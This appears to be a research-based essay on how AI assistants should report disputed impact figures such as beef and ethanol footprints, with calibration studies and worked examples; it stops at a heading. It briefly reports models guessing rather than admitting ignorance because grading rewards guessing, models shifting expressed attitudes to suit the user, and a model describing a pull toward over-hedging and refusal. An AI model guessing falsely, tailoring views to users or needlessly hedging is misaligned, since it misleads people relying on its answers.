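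Simply asking for a specific confidence level makes assistants' ranges more likely to contain the answer. GPT-5.4's ranges contained it 68.2% of the time when no level was stated, and 75.3% when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 90% intervals. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 67.0% to 73.6%. People who ask an assistant about a burger's impact hardly ever specify a confidence level, so the ranges they get may be even narrower than those in the tests.

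Words may reflect a model's confidence better than numbers do. *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* (2025) compared 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. The models' verbal hedges matched their accuracy better than the percentages they stated or the probabilities they assigned internally did. Accurate models didn't always have reliable confidence estimates. But readers disagree so much about what "likely" means that verbal hedges could lose much of their advantage in practice.

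### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A different kind of test provides evidence on one newer model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) asks models factual questions and allows them to say they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know, out of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In September 2026 the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

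A rate of 51% means that the model guesses wrongly on 51% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 51% of all its answers are wrong. If it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would guess wrongly on about 20 of the other 40 and decline to answer the rest. At 92%, it would guess wrongly on about 37.

A model can also get a low rate by declining too many questions. If the model that guesses wrongly on 20 questions starts declining 30 that it used to get right, its rate falls to 20 out of 70, or 29%, even though it makes just as many mistakes and gives fewer correct answers. The rate is therefore only informative alongside the share of correct answers. GPT-6 Astra's share was modestly higher than its predecessor's, so excessive declining probably doesn't explain its lower rate.

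These questions also have one right answer, which a model either can or can't give. An assistant can often give the rough size of a footprint but not the exact figure. Answering "I don't know" about beef would avoid an error, but it would also withhold a comparison with beans that the evidence strongly supports.

### Where does the overconfidence come from?

Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose argument Donaldson and colleagues summarise, blame the way developers train and grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer cost a point, guessing would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model would do better to hold back. More generally, if a wrong answer costs *c* points:

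guessing pays when the chance of being right is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

With no penalty, it always pays. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same criticism of ordinary grading, and its test penalises wrong answers.

This explains why a model would guess a date or a name. It less clearly explains narrow ranges, because few tests ask for a range. But giving a model credit only for its central figure does not teach it how wide the range around that figure should be. Even Hobor and colleagues, who wanted to measure uncertainty, had to mark requests for clarification as invalid responses, though they considered many of those requests appropriate.

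Epstein and colleagues have a different explanation, which they call a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model has a reasonable distribution of possible answers but uses only one slice of it each time and ignores the rest, including at least one of the tails. If the full distribution is right, then:

coverage = stated confidence × share of the distribution in the slice

With a slice of 65%, a 90% interval would contain the answer 58.5% of the time, and a 99% interval would contain it 64% of the time. These figures fit the nearly flat results for GPT-4o mini quite well.

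This explanation fits other results less well. The three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels widened their ranges when asked for more confidence, but not enough. Many ranges also miss simply because the central estimate is far off, in which case including the tails of the distribution doesn't help much. For American health statistics, Hobor and colleagues found that the models' median estimate was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%.

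A third possibility is that models anchor on figures in the question, as people do. Someone who asks "Does a steak really cause 100 kg of emissions?" might get a higher estimate than someone who asks without a number. The closest evidence comes from *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026), which asked how much a model would invest to preserve ecosystems. The answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for billions or trillions. The unit may have acted as an anchor, but the models may also have just mishandled very large numbers, which the paper mentions as a known weakness. None of these studies added a suggested figure to otherwise identical questions, which would be needed to show anchoring on footprints.

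### Do green attitudes tilt the estimates?

Kunkel and colleagues mainly studied the attitudes models express about the environment. They gave 31 models 17 statements from a German government survey, including one about worry over the environment we leave to future generations, and compared the responses with those of 2,552 people. On both of the survey's scales, emotional concern and what it calls "cognition", 19 models scored higher than the average German and four scored lower. Most were still within the normal range of human answers.

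The study doesn't show that assistants exaggerate environmental harm, because it didn't test any footprint estimates. Despite its name, the cognition scale measures opinions, such as whether the industrialised world has reached the limits of growth. Kunkel and colleagues explicitly exclude factual knowledge, such as the emissions from a kilogram of beef.

The researchers' closest question to an impact estimate was what a tonne of CO2 costs society, and here the models' answers were low instead. Most gave between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency, where two of the researchers (Hartwig and Gellrich) work, puts the figure at 300 euros. Low answers aren't necessarily mistakes, since the agency's figure depends on how much it discounts future damage. But eleven models gave 100 euros or less, close to the price of an EU emissions permit, so some of them may have confused what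 polluters pay with the damage they cause.

The footprint tests don't show consistent overestimation or underestimation either. GPT-3.5 overestimated most products in *AutoPCF*. But among the 17 products that Spillo and colleagues list as examples, o3-mini's estimates were too high for seven, too low for nine and exactly right for one. This count is only weak evidence because they chose the examples to illustrate different sizes of footprint, but o3-mini doesn't seem to exaggerate every footprint.

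There is better evidence that models adapt the attitudes they express to the user. Kunkel and colleagues posed as different users, such as a CFO or an employee of an environmental group, and measured how far three models' answers moved on the two ten-point scales combined. The average shift was 0.7 points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If figures shifted similarly, a cattle farmer and a climate activist could get different footprint estimates for the same steak, but nobody seems to have tested this.

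### Widening the ranges with past errors

If a model's ranges are too narrow in a consistent way, one can measure by how much and stretch them. This is the idea behind conformal prediction, which both Hobor and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues tried. In Hobor and colleagues' version, somebody who wants 90% ranges for product footprints would proceed like this:

1. Collect products with known footprints, say 19, and ask the model for an estimate and a range for each.
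2. Divide each error by the width of the model's range. If the model says 5 kg with a range of 4 to 6, and the true footprint is 8, the error is 3, the width is 2 and the score is 1.5.
3. Put the 19 scores in order and take the 18th smallest. (The rule is to multiply the number of products plus one by the confidence level, so 20 × 0.9 = 18.)
4. For each new product, multiply the width of the model's range by that score, and go that far above and below the estimate. If the 18th score is 2, then 5 kg with a range of 4 to 6 becomes 1 to 9.

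The method works even if nobody knows why the model is overconfident, because a new product of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, from smallest to largest. Its score therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th smallest, in which case the stretched range contains the true value.

Epstein and colleagues' version widens every range by the same amount at both ends. That is reasonable for powers of ten, but for products measured in kilograms, an amount large enough for a monitor would give a computer mouse a range that starts well below zero.

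The correction brought coverage close to the target in both studies. Epstein and colleagues also found that it more than halved a penalty score that counts both misses and unnecessary width in 99% ranges, so the wider ranges were better overall.

The guarantee depends on the new questions resembling the old ones. A model's errors on 19 laptops are a poor guide to how wrong it will be about beef. A company that estimates thousands of similar products under one standard could meet this condition, but a general assistant may be asked about steak, then ethanol, then its own water use.

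The guarantee also holds only on average. If 80% of the questions are easy and the ranges always contain the answer, while the other 20% are hard and the ranges contain it half the time, overall coverage is 90%. A user with a hard question would still get a range that is as likely to be wrong as right. Small samples can also make the ranges too wide. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of each dataset for the correction, which is at most 30 questions. With 30 questions, the rule for 95% ranges uses the largest score, so one very bad answer can make every range much wider.

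The most important limitation for disputed figures is that the method requires true values for calibration. If all 19 footprints came from studies that left out land-use change, the corrected ranges would contain the figures from such studies 90% of the time, but could still be far too low for someone who wants land-use change included.

### Asking again, thinking longer and looking things up

Epstein and colleagues' tunnel theory suggests a way to correct a model's ranges without knowing the true answers. If the model uses a different slice of its distribution each time it answers, one can ask the same question many times and combine the ranges.

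For instance, suppose the possible answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each slice covers 65% of them. One slice might run from 10 to 75 and another from 30 to 95. The lower ends of the slices' 90% ranges would vary from 3.25 to 38.25, with 5% of them below 5. The upper ends would vary from 61.75 to 96.75, with 95% of them below 95. The combined range is therefore 5 to 95, which is exactly the correct 90% range.

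Epstein and colleagues prove that this works in general if their theory is true and the model makes no other errors. But repetition can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. An assistant that has learned only the old figure of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request could give it a hundred times, and the combined range would still be around 3 Wh.

A more direct method builds the ranges from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers before it writes one. This raised GPT-4o mini's coverage from 63% to 85% for 90% intervals and from 64% to 90% for 99% intervals. The method needs no record of the model's past errors, but the other companies whose models were tested didn't give outsiders enough of these probabilities to use it.

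Letting a model reason for longer has had mixed results. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit across the models they tested, and Renda and colleagues found no meaningful change. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, but GPT-5.1's hardly changed. On Michael and colleagues' questions about age at death, reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%.

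These results may be consistent if reasoning helps only when there is something to work out. A model can use facts about life expectancy to infer that a guess at someone's age at death is very unlikely to be right to within a year, but it can't work out an obscure survey result by reasoning. Footprints involve both kinds of problem, since an assistant can calculate the emissions from 2 kg of aluminium but has to recall or find how much aluminium is in a chair.

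Web search might supply that kind of fact, but in a small experiment on up to 100 questions, Hobor and colleagues found that it made estimates worse more often than better. It raised the typical error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2, which had been the least accurate, seemed to improve, but that could be chance. The exact statistics weren't online, so the models may have found figures for slightly different groups and relied on them too much.

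Search did help when the useful information was available. The models Qin and Andriushchenko tested generally did better with the news search than without it, especially the weaker ones. Their coverage was about 86% on questions where they searched once and 65% where they searched five times, probably because they searched more on harder questions.

Assistants that look up footprints could run into both situations. The web has plenty of figures for beef, but one may count land-use change and the next may not. Zhang and Iyer report that when experts used search engines and chatbots to pick the closest emission factor for a plastic, their average error was 143%. Estimating the factor from a weighted mix of similar materials reduced the error to 23%.

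## Should an assistant give one number, a range or none?

When an assistant finds a dozen figures for beef, it can give one figure, a range with the conditions behind it, or no figure. For most disputed impact figures, the most useful reply is a central value with a range and the one or two choices that affect the value most.

### The case for one number

The economist Charles Manski tells a story in which an adviser offers President Lyndon Johnson a range for an economic forecast. Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Johnson had a point, because people put numbers into budgets and spreadsheets, where each cell takes one value.

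A shared number also makes comparison possible. British companies that report their emissions multiply their fuel use by the same government conversion factors. If companies could pick their own factors from a range, they could cut their reported emissions by choosing lower ones. Even if a common factor is somewhat wrong, readers can still tell which of two companies burned more oil.

Some decisions depend only on the average. If 1,000 people in a canteen switch from beef to beans, the total saving is 1,000 times the average saving per person, however much individual savings differ.

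Someone who gets no figure from an assistant may use the first one they find in a search. In 2025, a search for ChatGPT's energy use would probably have turned up 3 Wh per request, a figure nobody had measured. A rough estimate from an assistant that has compared several sources should usually be better than the first search result.

### What a range adds

Manski calls exact conclusions that the evidence can't support "incredible certitude". One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills before the US Congress would cost. In March 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health care reforms would reduce the federal deficit by 138 billion dollars between 2010 and 2019. It gave no range, although the result depended on how employers, insurers and patients would react to the new law.

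Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which opposing sides make exact predictions that can't both be right. For example, a driver can read either that corn ethanol emits 51.4 g CO2e per megajoule or that it emits 115.7 g. Manski would rather have researchers show how adding assumptions narrows their conclusions. Readers can then stop at the last assumption they find believable.

A range can also show when finding out more is worthwhile. Suppose a canteen with 1,000 diners could replace one beef meal a week with beans. It would lose 20,000 euros a year in sales, and it values each tonne of CO2e avoided at 100 euros. Its beef is equally likely to come from dairy herds or from herds kept only for beef. The change would save 170 kg of CO2e per diner a year in the first case and 510 kg in the second.

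The average saving is 340 kg per diner, or 340 tonnes in total. That is worth 34,000 euros, so the canteen should go ahead, with an expected net benefit of 14,000 euros. But if the beef comes from dairy herds, the saving is worth only 17,000 euros and the canteen would lose 3,000. The canteen could instead ask its supplier first and make the change only if the beef comes from beef herds. It would then gain 31,000 euros half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 15,500. That is 1,500 euros more than it would expect to gain without asking, but a manager who saw only "340 kg" would have no reason to ask.

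Defenders of single numbers can reply that a legislature needs one agreed figure, or every debate about a bill will turn into a debate about its cost. Manski considers arguments of this kind in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020) and concludes that they hold in limited contexts at most. Company emissions reports look like one of those contexts, because everyone has to use the same factor. An assistant talking to a diner doesn't need a single agreed figure, since nothing goes wrong if two neighbours hear slightly different figures for beef.

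Readers often fail to notice how wide a range is, but an assistant can make the width clearer by adding a familiar comparison. Assistants also tend to make their ranges too narrow, which they can partly correct by widening them.

### Does admitting doubt help those who profit from delay?

In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The company only needed smokers to believe that scientists hadn't settled whether cigarettes were safe. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how a few scientists who had worked with the tobacco industry later helped spread doubt about acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

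A beef company could similarly use an assistant that keeps telling people that estimates vary widely. The statement is true, but it might persuade many people to put off a change that would reduce emissions under every estimate.

But this tactic works only if people don't hear how far the doubt extends. Not knowing whether a change would save 100 kg or 1,000 kg is different from not knowing whether it would save anything, and a range makes that clear. It also shows that the saving could be larger or smaller than the usual figure. In the experiments on trust, a vague statement of doubt reduced trust more than a range did, so an assistant that doesn't want to help the doubters should say how large the uncertainty is.

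An exact figure is also easier to attack than a range. If a campaigner insists that giving up beef saves 511.7 kg, a farmer who can prove that giving up the local beef would save only 150 kg seems to have refuted the whole case. If the campaigner had said "100 to 1,000 kg, depending on the beef", the farmer's figure would have fallen within the range.

This reply works less well for corn ethanol, because it is unclear even whether the fuel is better or worse than petrol. Ethanol producers may well benefit if an assistant admits this uncertainty. The assistant should admit it anyway, but it can add that keeping the current policy also relies on one set of estimates being right.

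### The case for giving no number

A made-up figure looks just like a measured one, so the reader can't tell that it deserves less trust. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The first, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The second, o4-mini, declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Declining about half of the questions therefore lowered accuracy by two percentage points and removed about two thirds of the errors.

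If someone asks how much water a new data centre uses and its owner has published nothing, it would be better for an assistant to say that no published figure exists and that the site's water permit, if it is public, would at least give an upper limit. An assistant could multiply a few national averages to produce a plausible figure, but a local newspaper might then print it.

However, some information about the size of an impact is usually available. An assistant that has no footprint for a particular chair can still base a rough figure on the footprints of other chairs, and declining to give one would waste that information.

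### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these values include honesty, which covers being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with an older version and found the two similar in practice.

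In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". When they are unsure of a quantity, they should use round numbers and words such as "about", and give a range where appropriate. For example, a model may say that "over 100" or "100-150" species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not that 127 did. Models should avoid expressing their own uncertainty as percentages or confidence intervals unless asked.

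This guidance would allow "about 300 kg, and possibly anything from 100 to 1,000". The word "about" alone wouldn't be enough, because in experiments it didn't make readers see a number as less certain. Leaving out percentages could make the ranges worse, because models give wider and more accurate ranges when asked for a specific confidence level. An assistant could avoid this by working out a 90% range and then presenting it in ordinary words.

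One of OpenAI's examples shows how easy it is to miss a disagreement between methods. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web and answer "approximately 6,972,807", with a date and source, rather than give the 2022 census result of 6,109,644, which is probably out of date. Seven digits are too precise for an approximate figure. The newer figure is also 14% higher, far more than a country normally grows in two or three years. The two sources probably count or adjust differently, as two studies of beef might, but a user given either answer wouldn't learn that.

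OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't tell a model when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −6 points, and that *p* is the chance of being right:

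- a confident answer earns 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 6
- a hedged answer earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- no answer earns 0

The model should then decline to answer when it is less than 50% sure, hedge when it is between 50% and about 83% sure, and answer plainly above that. If a confident wrong answer loses only 2 points instead of 6, the model should answer plainly whenever it is more than 50% sure and never hedge, even though the outcomes are ranked in the same order. OpenAI partly deals with this by telling models to take more care when a mistake would do more harm.

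*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It sets "standards of honesty that are substantially higher" than those in many ordinary accounts of ethics (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Under the constitution, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and shouldn't be deliberately vague. It should give balanced information where informed people disagree over values or ambiguous evidence, but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. In its summary, *Claude new constitution*, Anthropic says it also wants nuance when there is "moral uncertainty and disagreement".

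Anthropic treats needless caveats as a real drawback. A commentary on Claude's constitution, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, describes asking several Claude models about the document. Claude Mythos Preview's answer highlighted the principle that "unhelpfulness is never trivially safe" and described "something like an internal pull toward hedging and refusal". A model's description of its own workings is weak evidence about them, but Anthropic has at least told the model to avoid over-hedging.

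Neither OpenAI's 2025 guidance nor Anthropic's constitution explains how to choose what a disputed figure should count, which is the hardest part of reporting one. A model can't be calibrated about "the footprint of a burger" until someone has made that choice. Under OpenAI's guidance, a model should answer factual questions from the best evidence and generally avoid taking a side on moral ones. But the social cost of carbon involves both, since it combines a forecast of damage with a judgement about how much future people count. A model that quotes a single figure for it has taken a side on the moral question, perhaps without showing that it did.

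Published standards also don't guarantee how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure the gap.

### A procedure for disputed numbers

An assistant could fill the gap in these standards by working through eight steps before it answers.

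1. **Identify the decision.** This determines how exact the number has to be. If the person asks what a change would save, the assistant should look for evidence on what would change and not just quote the product's share of existing emissions.
2. **Choose the functional unit.** It should match the way the person thinks about the choice, such as meals per week. If the question is ambiguous, the assistant can pick the likeliest meaning and say so. OpenAI's 2025 guidance recommends this when somebody asks about colleges in Rochester without saying which Rochester.
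3. **Give a central value and a range.** The number of digits should fit the range. If the top of the range is more than twice the bottom, one significant figure is usually enough.
4. **Name the one or two choices that move the number most.** To find them, the assistant can change one assumption at a time and recalculate.
5. **Say whether the ranking survives.** This is often what the person wanted to know, and it may be much more certain than either number.
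6. **Separate facts from values.** If the result depends on how much animals or future people matter, the assistant should show the result under each view or ask which one the person holds.
7. **Give the source and the date.** A reader can then check the figure, and notice when it has become too old.
8. **Say what would change the answer.** This could be a detail that the person can supply, such as the country the beef comes from, or research that nobody has done yet.

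The reply rarely needs all eight. If someone asks only whether beef or beans are better for the climate, the assistant can just answer "beans, by a wide margin", because no choice of method or farm would reverse the ranking. It should include more if the options are close, as with chicken and eggs, or if the person plans to publish the number or spend money based on it.

An assistant should decline to give a number when nobody has measured anything comparable, or when the result depends almost entirely on the method. In the pork study, for example, two methods gave toxicity scores that differed 241-fold, so any central value would be arbitrary. The assistant should also avoid a single number when the answer depends on the person's own values. An estimate of how many animals a wheat field kills could be 15 or about 20,000 per hectare, depending on whether insects count, so the assistant can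 give both figures and explain the difference. When it gives no estimate, it can often still say which option is better, give an upper limit or suggest whom to ask.

### How much does a weekly bean meal save?

Suppose somebody asks how much carbon they would save by replacing one beef meal a week with beans. They are probably deciding whether the change is worth the trouble, so a rough annual figure is enough. A reasonable basis for comparison is a year of weekly meals, each with 100 grams of raw beef or enough beans to supply the same protein.

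Raw beef is about a fifth protein, so each meal supplies 20 grams and 52 meals supply 1,040 grams. Poore and Nemecek give emissions per 100 grams of protein, so:

saving per year = 10.4 × (beef's emissions − beans' emissions)

Their average is 50 kg CO2e for beef from beef herds, 17 kg for beef from dairy herds and 0.8 kg for beans and other pulses. If half of the person's beef comes from each kind of herd, the average for beef is 33.5 kg and the saving is 10.4 × (33.5 − 0.8) = 340 kg a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

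| Assumption | Saving (kg CO2e a year) |
|---|---|
| Half of the beef from each kind of herd | 340 |
| Average beef from dairy herds | 170 |
| Average beef from beef herds | 510 |
| Low-impact beef from dairy herds | 86 |
| High-impact beef from beef herds | 1,080 |
| Methane weighted over 20 years, if it makes up half of beef's footprint | 670 |
| Half as many beans | 344 |

The kind of beef matters most and the amount of beans hardly matters, so the assistant can leave out the protein content of beans.

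The low figure for beef, 86 kg, is the 10th percentile for dairy herds, and the high figure, 1,080 kg, is the 90th percentile for beef herds. If each kind of herd supplies half of the beef, about 5% of production falls below this range and about 5% above it, so the range covers roughly 90%. The range rounds to 100 to 1,000 kg, with 300 kg as the central value. Someone who buys beef from many farms over the year will probably end up nearer the middle.

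The range covers differences between farms but not every difference in method. Schmidinger and Stehfest's figure for Brazilian beef includes the land's carbon and would put the 52 beef meals at about 1,700 kg, well above the range.

The saving from buying less beef also depends on how farmers and other buyers respond. Lower demand may reduce the price slightly, so other people eat a little more. If farmers cut production by 0.7 kg (an invented figure) for every kilogram the person gives up, the saving falls from 340 kg to about 240 kg. But giving up beef from dairy herds may save more than 170 kg, because whoever eats it instead may buy less beef from beef herds. Neither effect would take a typical saving outside 100 to 1,000 kg.

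Petrol's life cycle emissions are 92 g per megajoule, or nearly 3 kg per litre, since a litre contains about 32 megajoules. Saving 300 kg of emissions is therefore like burning about 100 litres less petrol.

### Three replies

A falsely precise reply might read:

> Replacing one beef meal a week with beans saves 511.7 kg of CO2e a year.

An over-hedged one might read:

> The carbon footprint of food depends on farming methods, location, transport and other factors. Estimates vary widely and experts disagree. Beans may have a lower footprint than beef in some cases, but it isn't possible to say by how much.

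A sound reply might read:

> Replacing 100 grams of beef a week with beans containing the same amount of protein would save about 300 kg of CO2e a year, roughly what you'd save by burning 100 litres less petrol. The saving could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000 kg, depending mostly on how the cattle were raised. Even low-impact beef causes more than ten times the emissions of beans. These figures come from Poore and Nemecek's 2018 review of farms worldwide, which used data from around 2010. They don't include the carbon that pasture could absorb if trees grew back, which would make the saving larger. If you tell me your usual portion and where your beef comes from, I can give you a closer estimate.

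The sound reply answers the question in its first sentence. The falsely precise reply answers it too, and its arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 511.7 depends on all of the beef coming from beef herds. The decimal is also meaningless, because adding one gram of beef to each meal would change the total by 5 kg. The over-hedged reply gives no amount, so the person can't tell whether the change is worth making.

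The second sentence gives the portion size, which both of the bad replies leave out. Someone who eats 200-gram steaks can double the figure without asking again.

The third sentence gives the range and its main cause. The over-hedged reply lists three causes without indicating which matters most, so a reader might look for local beef when the kind of herd matters much more.

The fourth sentence compares beef and beans directly, and the over-hedged reply gets this comparison wrong. It says that beans "may" have a lower footprint "in some cases", but the evidence shows that their footprint is much lower, even compared with low-impact beef.

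In the next two sentences, the assistant gives the source, its age and the main thing it leaves out. It also explains that the omission makes the saving look too small, which is more useful than a general warning that the study has limitations. In the last sentence, the assistant asks for the two details that would narrow the range most.

The assistant shouldn't tell the person to eat beans, because whether saving 300 kg a year is worth giving up a weekly burger depends on how much they enjoy the burger, what they can afford and perhaps how they feel about cattle.

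### Changing the reply for different users

A casual user, who asks while cooking or out of curiosity, needs less:

> The figure is about 300 kg of CO2e a year, the same as 100 litres of petrol. It could be three times higher or lower depending on the beef, but beans are far better for the climate either way.

This version leaves out the source, the portion and the carbon in the land, all of which the assistant can supply if asked. It keeps the range and the comparison with beans, because without them the person might take 300 kg as exact or think the difference from beans is small.

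A company that wants to print a claim on packets of bean chilli needs a more cautious answer:

> Published figures suggest that replacing 100 grams of beef with beans saves about 2 to 20 kg of CO2e per meal, but I wouldn't print a number from that range because it describes beans and beef from around the world in about 2010, and your chilli also has other ingredients, processing and packaging. The evidence supports saying that beans cause much lower greenhouse gas emissions than beef for the same amount of protein, as long as you cite the source and make clear that this isn't a measurement of your product. To print a number, you'd need a life cycle assessment of the chilli, a specific kind of beef to compare it with and an independent review. It's also worth checking the advertising rules where you sell it.

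The assistant now gives the figure per meal instead of per year, because customers buy one packet at a time. It also leaves out the central value of about 6 kg per meal, which it would give a diner. If that figure is double the true value, a diner who acts on it loses very little, but a company could print it on thousands of packets and mislead people who can't check it.

Someone might also want ammunition. Suppose a user's brother insists that giving up beef makes no difference, and the user asks for the biggest number available:

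> The saving is about 1,000 kg of CO2e a year if his beef comes from high-impact farms, but a typical figure is about 300 kg. If you quote only the 1,000, he can correctly reply that most beef has much lower emissions. It's harder for him to dispute that even low-impact beef causes more than ten times the emissions of beans.

The user gets the high figure they asked for. OpenAI's 2025 guidance says that models should generally agree to argue for one side, such as in an essay in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys. But it also says that, by default, a model shouldn't change its facts to suit the phrasing of a question or withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. The assistant therefore puts the condition in the same sentence as the 1,000 kg, so anyone who copies the sentence into a family chat also copies the condition. If the brother asked for the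 smallest number, he should get about 100 kg for low-impact beef from dairy herds, along with the same typical figure of 300 kg.

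## How can calibration be tested when the true value is unknown?

An assistant might say that a weekly bean meal saves 100 to 1,000 kg of CO2e a year, but no instrument can show whether that range is right. A weather forecast is easier to check because tomorrow's temperature can be measured as a single number. The saving from the beans has one value if the analyst counts emissions from farms and shops, and a higher one if the analyst also counts the carbon that unused pasture could absorb. Somebody has to choose between these definitions before coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value, can be tested.

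Donaldson and colleagues write that life cycle assessment has no clear ground truth and no agreed procedure for settling disagreements between experts. They also warn that a test based on published numbers can mark a correct answer wrong. Many product types have only a few studies, so an accurate estimate for an unusual factory may match none of them.

Testers can use several substitutes for the unknown true value, but an assistant can do well on any one of them and still mislead its users.

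### Putting the method in the question

The simplest solution is to specify the method. Instead of asking for the footprint of bread, a tester could ask:

> What is the carbon footprint of an 800-gram wholegrain loaf made in Britain from high-yield wheat? Count all emissions from the field to the bakery gate, divide them among by-products by mass, and use 100-year warming potentials. Give a central value and a 90% range.

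The bread study by Goucher and colleagues gives the answer as 0.589 kg CO2e. An assistant that hasn't seen the study doesn't know how much fertiliser the farm used or how much gas the ovens burned, so it still needs to give a range.

Unpublished answers make better tests, because a model may reproduce published ones from its training data, as o3-mini probably did with the jeans. A tester can take a company's unpublished inventory, apply the stated method and keep the result private. The tester can then get several questions from the same data by changing one rule at a time, which gave three different footprints for milk in the example of the invented dairy farm.

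The recalculated answer has errors of its own. The loaf's footprint could be about 14% higher or lower, depending on how much nitrous oxide the soil emits. A range of 0.58 to 0.60 would pass the test, although nobody knows the footprint that precisely.

Instructions that look complete can also leave gaps. If a question about windows doesn't say how long they last, one analyst may assume 25 years, while another assumes 50 and gets half the manufacturing emissions per year of use. Two analysts should therefore calculate each answer independently, and the tester should rewrite any question on which they disagree.

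The main weakness of testing with fully specified questions is that the tester has already made the hardest decision, which is where to set the boundary. An assistant that does well on these questions may still choose a boundary for ordinary users without telling them.

### Company declarations as an answer key

Companies have published footprints for thousands of products, so testers have a readily available set of reference answers. *PCFBench* scores models' totals against such declared footprints, but the declarations contain mistakes.

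For *The Carbon Catalogue, carbon footprints of 866 commercial products* (2022), Meinrenken, Chen and colleagues started with 1,597 footprints that companies had reported to CDP, which collects environmental data from businesses. They removed blank entries, services and products with too little detail, which left 943. They then rejected 77 because the footprint per kilogram of product was unrealistic. They corrected some other mistakes, such as figures in tonnes that companies had entered as kilograms.

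Suppose a tester misses such errors and 8% of the answer key is badly wrong, about the share that Meinrenken and colleagues rejected. If an assistant's 90% ranges contain 90% of the true values, they would contain only about 83% of the values in the key (0.92 × 90%), and the assistant would look overconfident.

A product's declared footprint can also change when the product itself doesn't. Companies reported a change in footprint for 250 of the products in the catalogue, and they attributed 46 of those changes at least partly to a revised model or revised inputs.

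Independent checking doesn't remove all of these problems. Brisson Stapel, Balouktsi and colleagues (2024), in *Type III Environmental Product Declarations*, examined 12,962 digital declarations for building products, which outside reviewers are supposed to have verified. They found 693 that were labelled with an older edition of the European standard but followed the newer one. They removed 2,097 expired declarations, 330 that lacked important information such as the functional unit, and 66 with unsuitable units. These are mostly faults in the files and don't show that the footprints are wrong. But a program that builds an answer key from such files could easily compare a figure per square metre with one per kilogram. Soust Verdaguer (2025) reports that a growing number of studies find inconsistencies in these declarations.

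Testers can also clean the data too much. *CF-RAG* (2025), which presents a set of questions about carbon footprint documents, used a program to flag products whose footprints were far from the average. Reviewers found that all 56 flagged products matched the source documents. Deleting them would have removed the unusual products on which an overconfident assistant is most likely to fail.

### Does the range contain the published estimates?

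When a question leaves the method open, a tester can collect published estimates and count how many fall inside the assistant's range. For corn ethanol, the seven totals compared earlier are 51.4, 53.6, 73.2, 74, 90.3, 115.7 and 177 g CO2e per megajoule. A range of 50 to 120 g contains six of them, so its literature coverage is 86%. A range of 50 to 55 g contains only two, so the assistant either doesn't know about the disagreement or isn't reporting it.

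However, there isn't an 86% chance that ethanol's footprint lies between 50 and 120 g, because the estimates aren't independent measurements of one quantity. The 74 g estimate leaves out land-use change. The 90.3 g and 115.7 g estimates both use Lark and colleagues' figure for American land, so an error in that figure would affect both. Three more papers based on the GREET model would probably raise the range's literature coverage without adding evidence about the soil. If every study made the same mistake, the test wouldn't detect it.

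Repetition has the same effect. An assistant tested against news articles from 2025 would have needed to include the unmeasured figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT request to score well.

Careful work can lower an assistant's literature coverage. For wind power, an assistant that gives the harmonised range has lower coverage than one that gives the full published range, although the harmonised range is probably more useful to the reader.

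Testers can reduce these problems by counting separate models or datasets instead of papers and grouping the estimates by method. An assistant could get full credit for saying that ethanol emits about 50 to 75 g if land-use change adds less than 30 g, and 90 to 180 g if it adds more than 40 g. That answer covers all seven estimates and shows why they differ.

### Matching the experts' confidence

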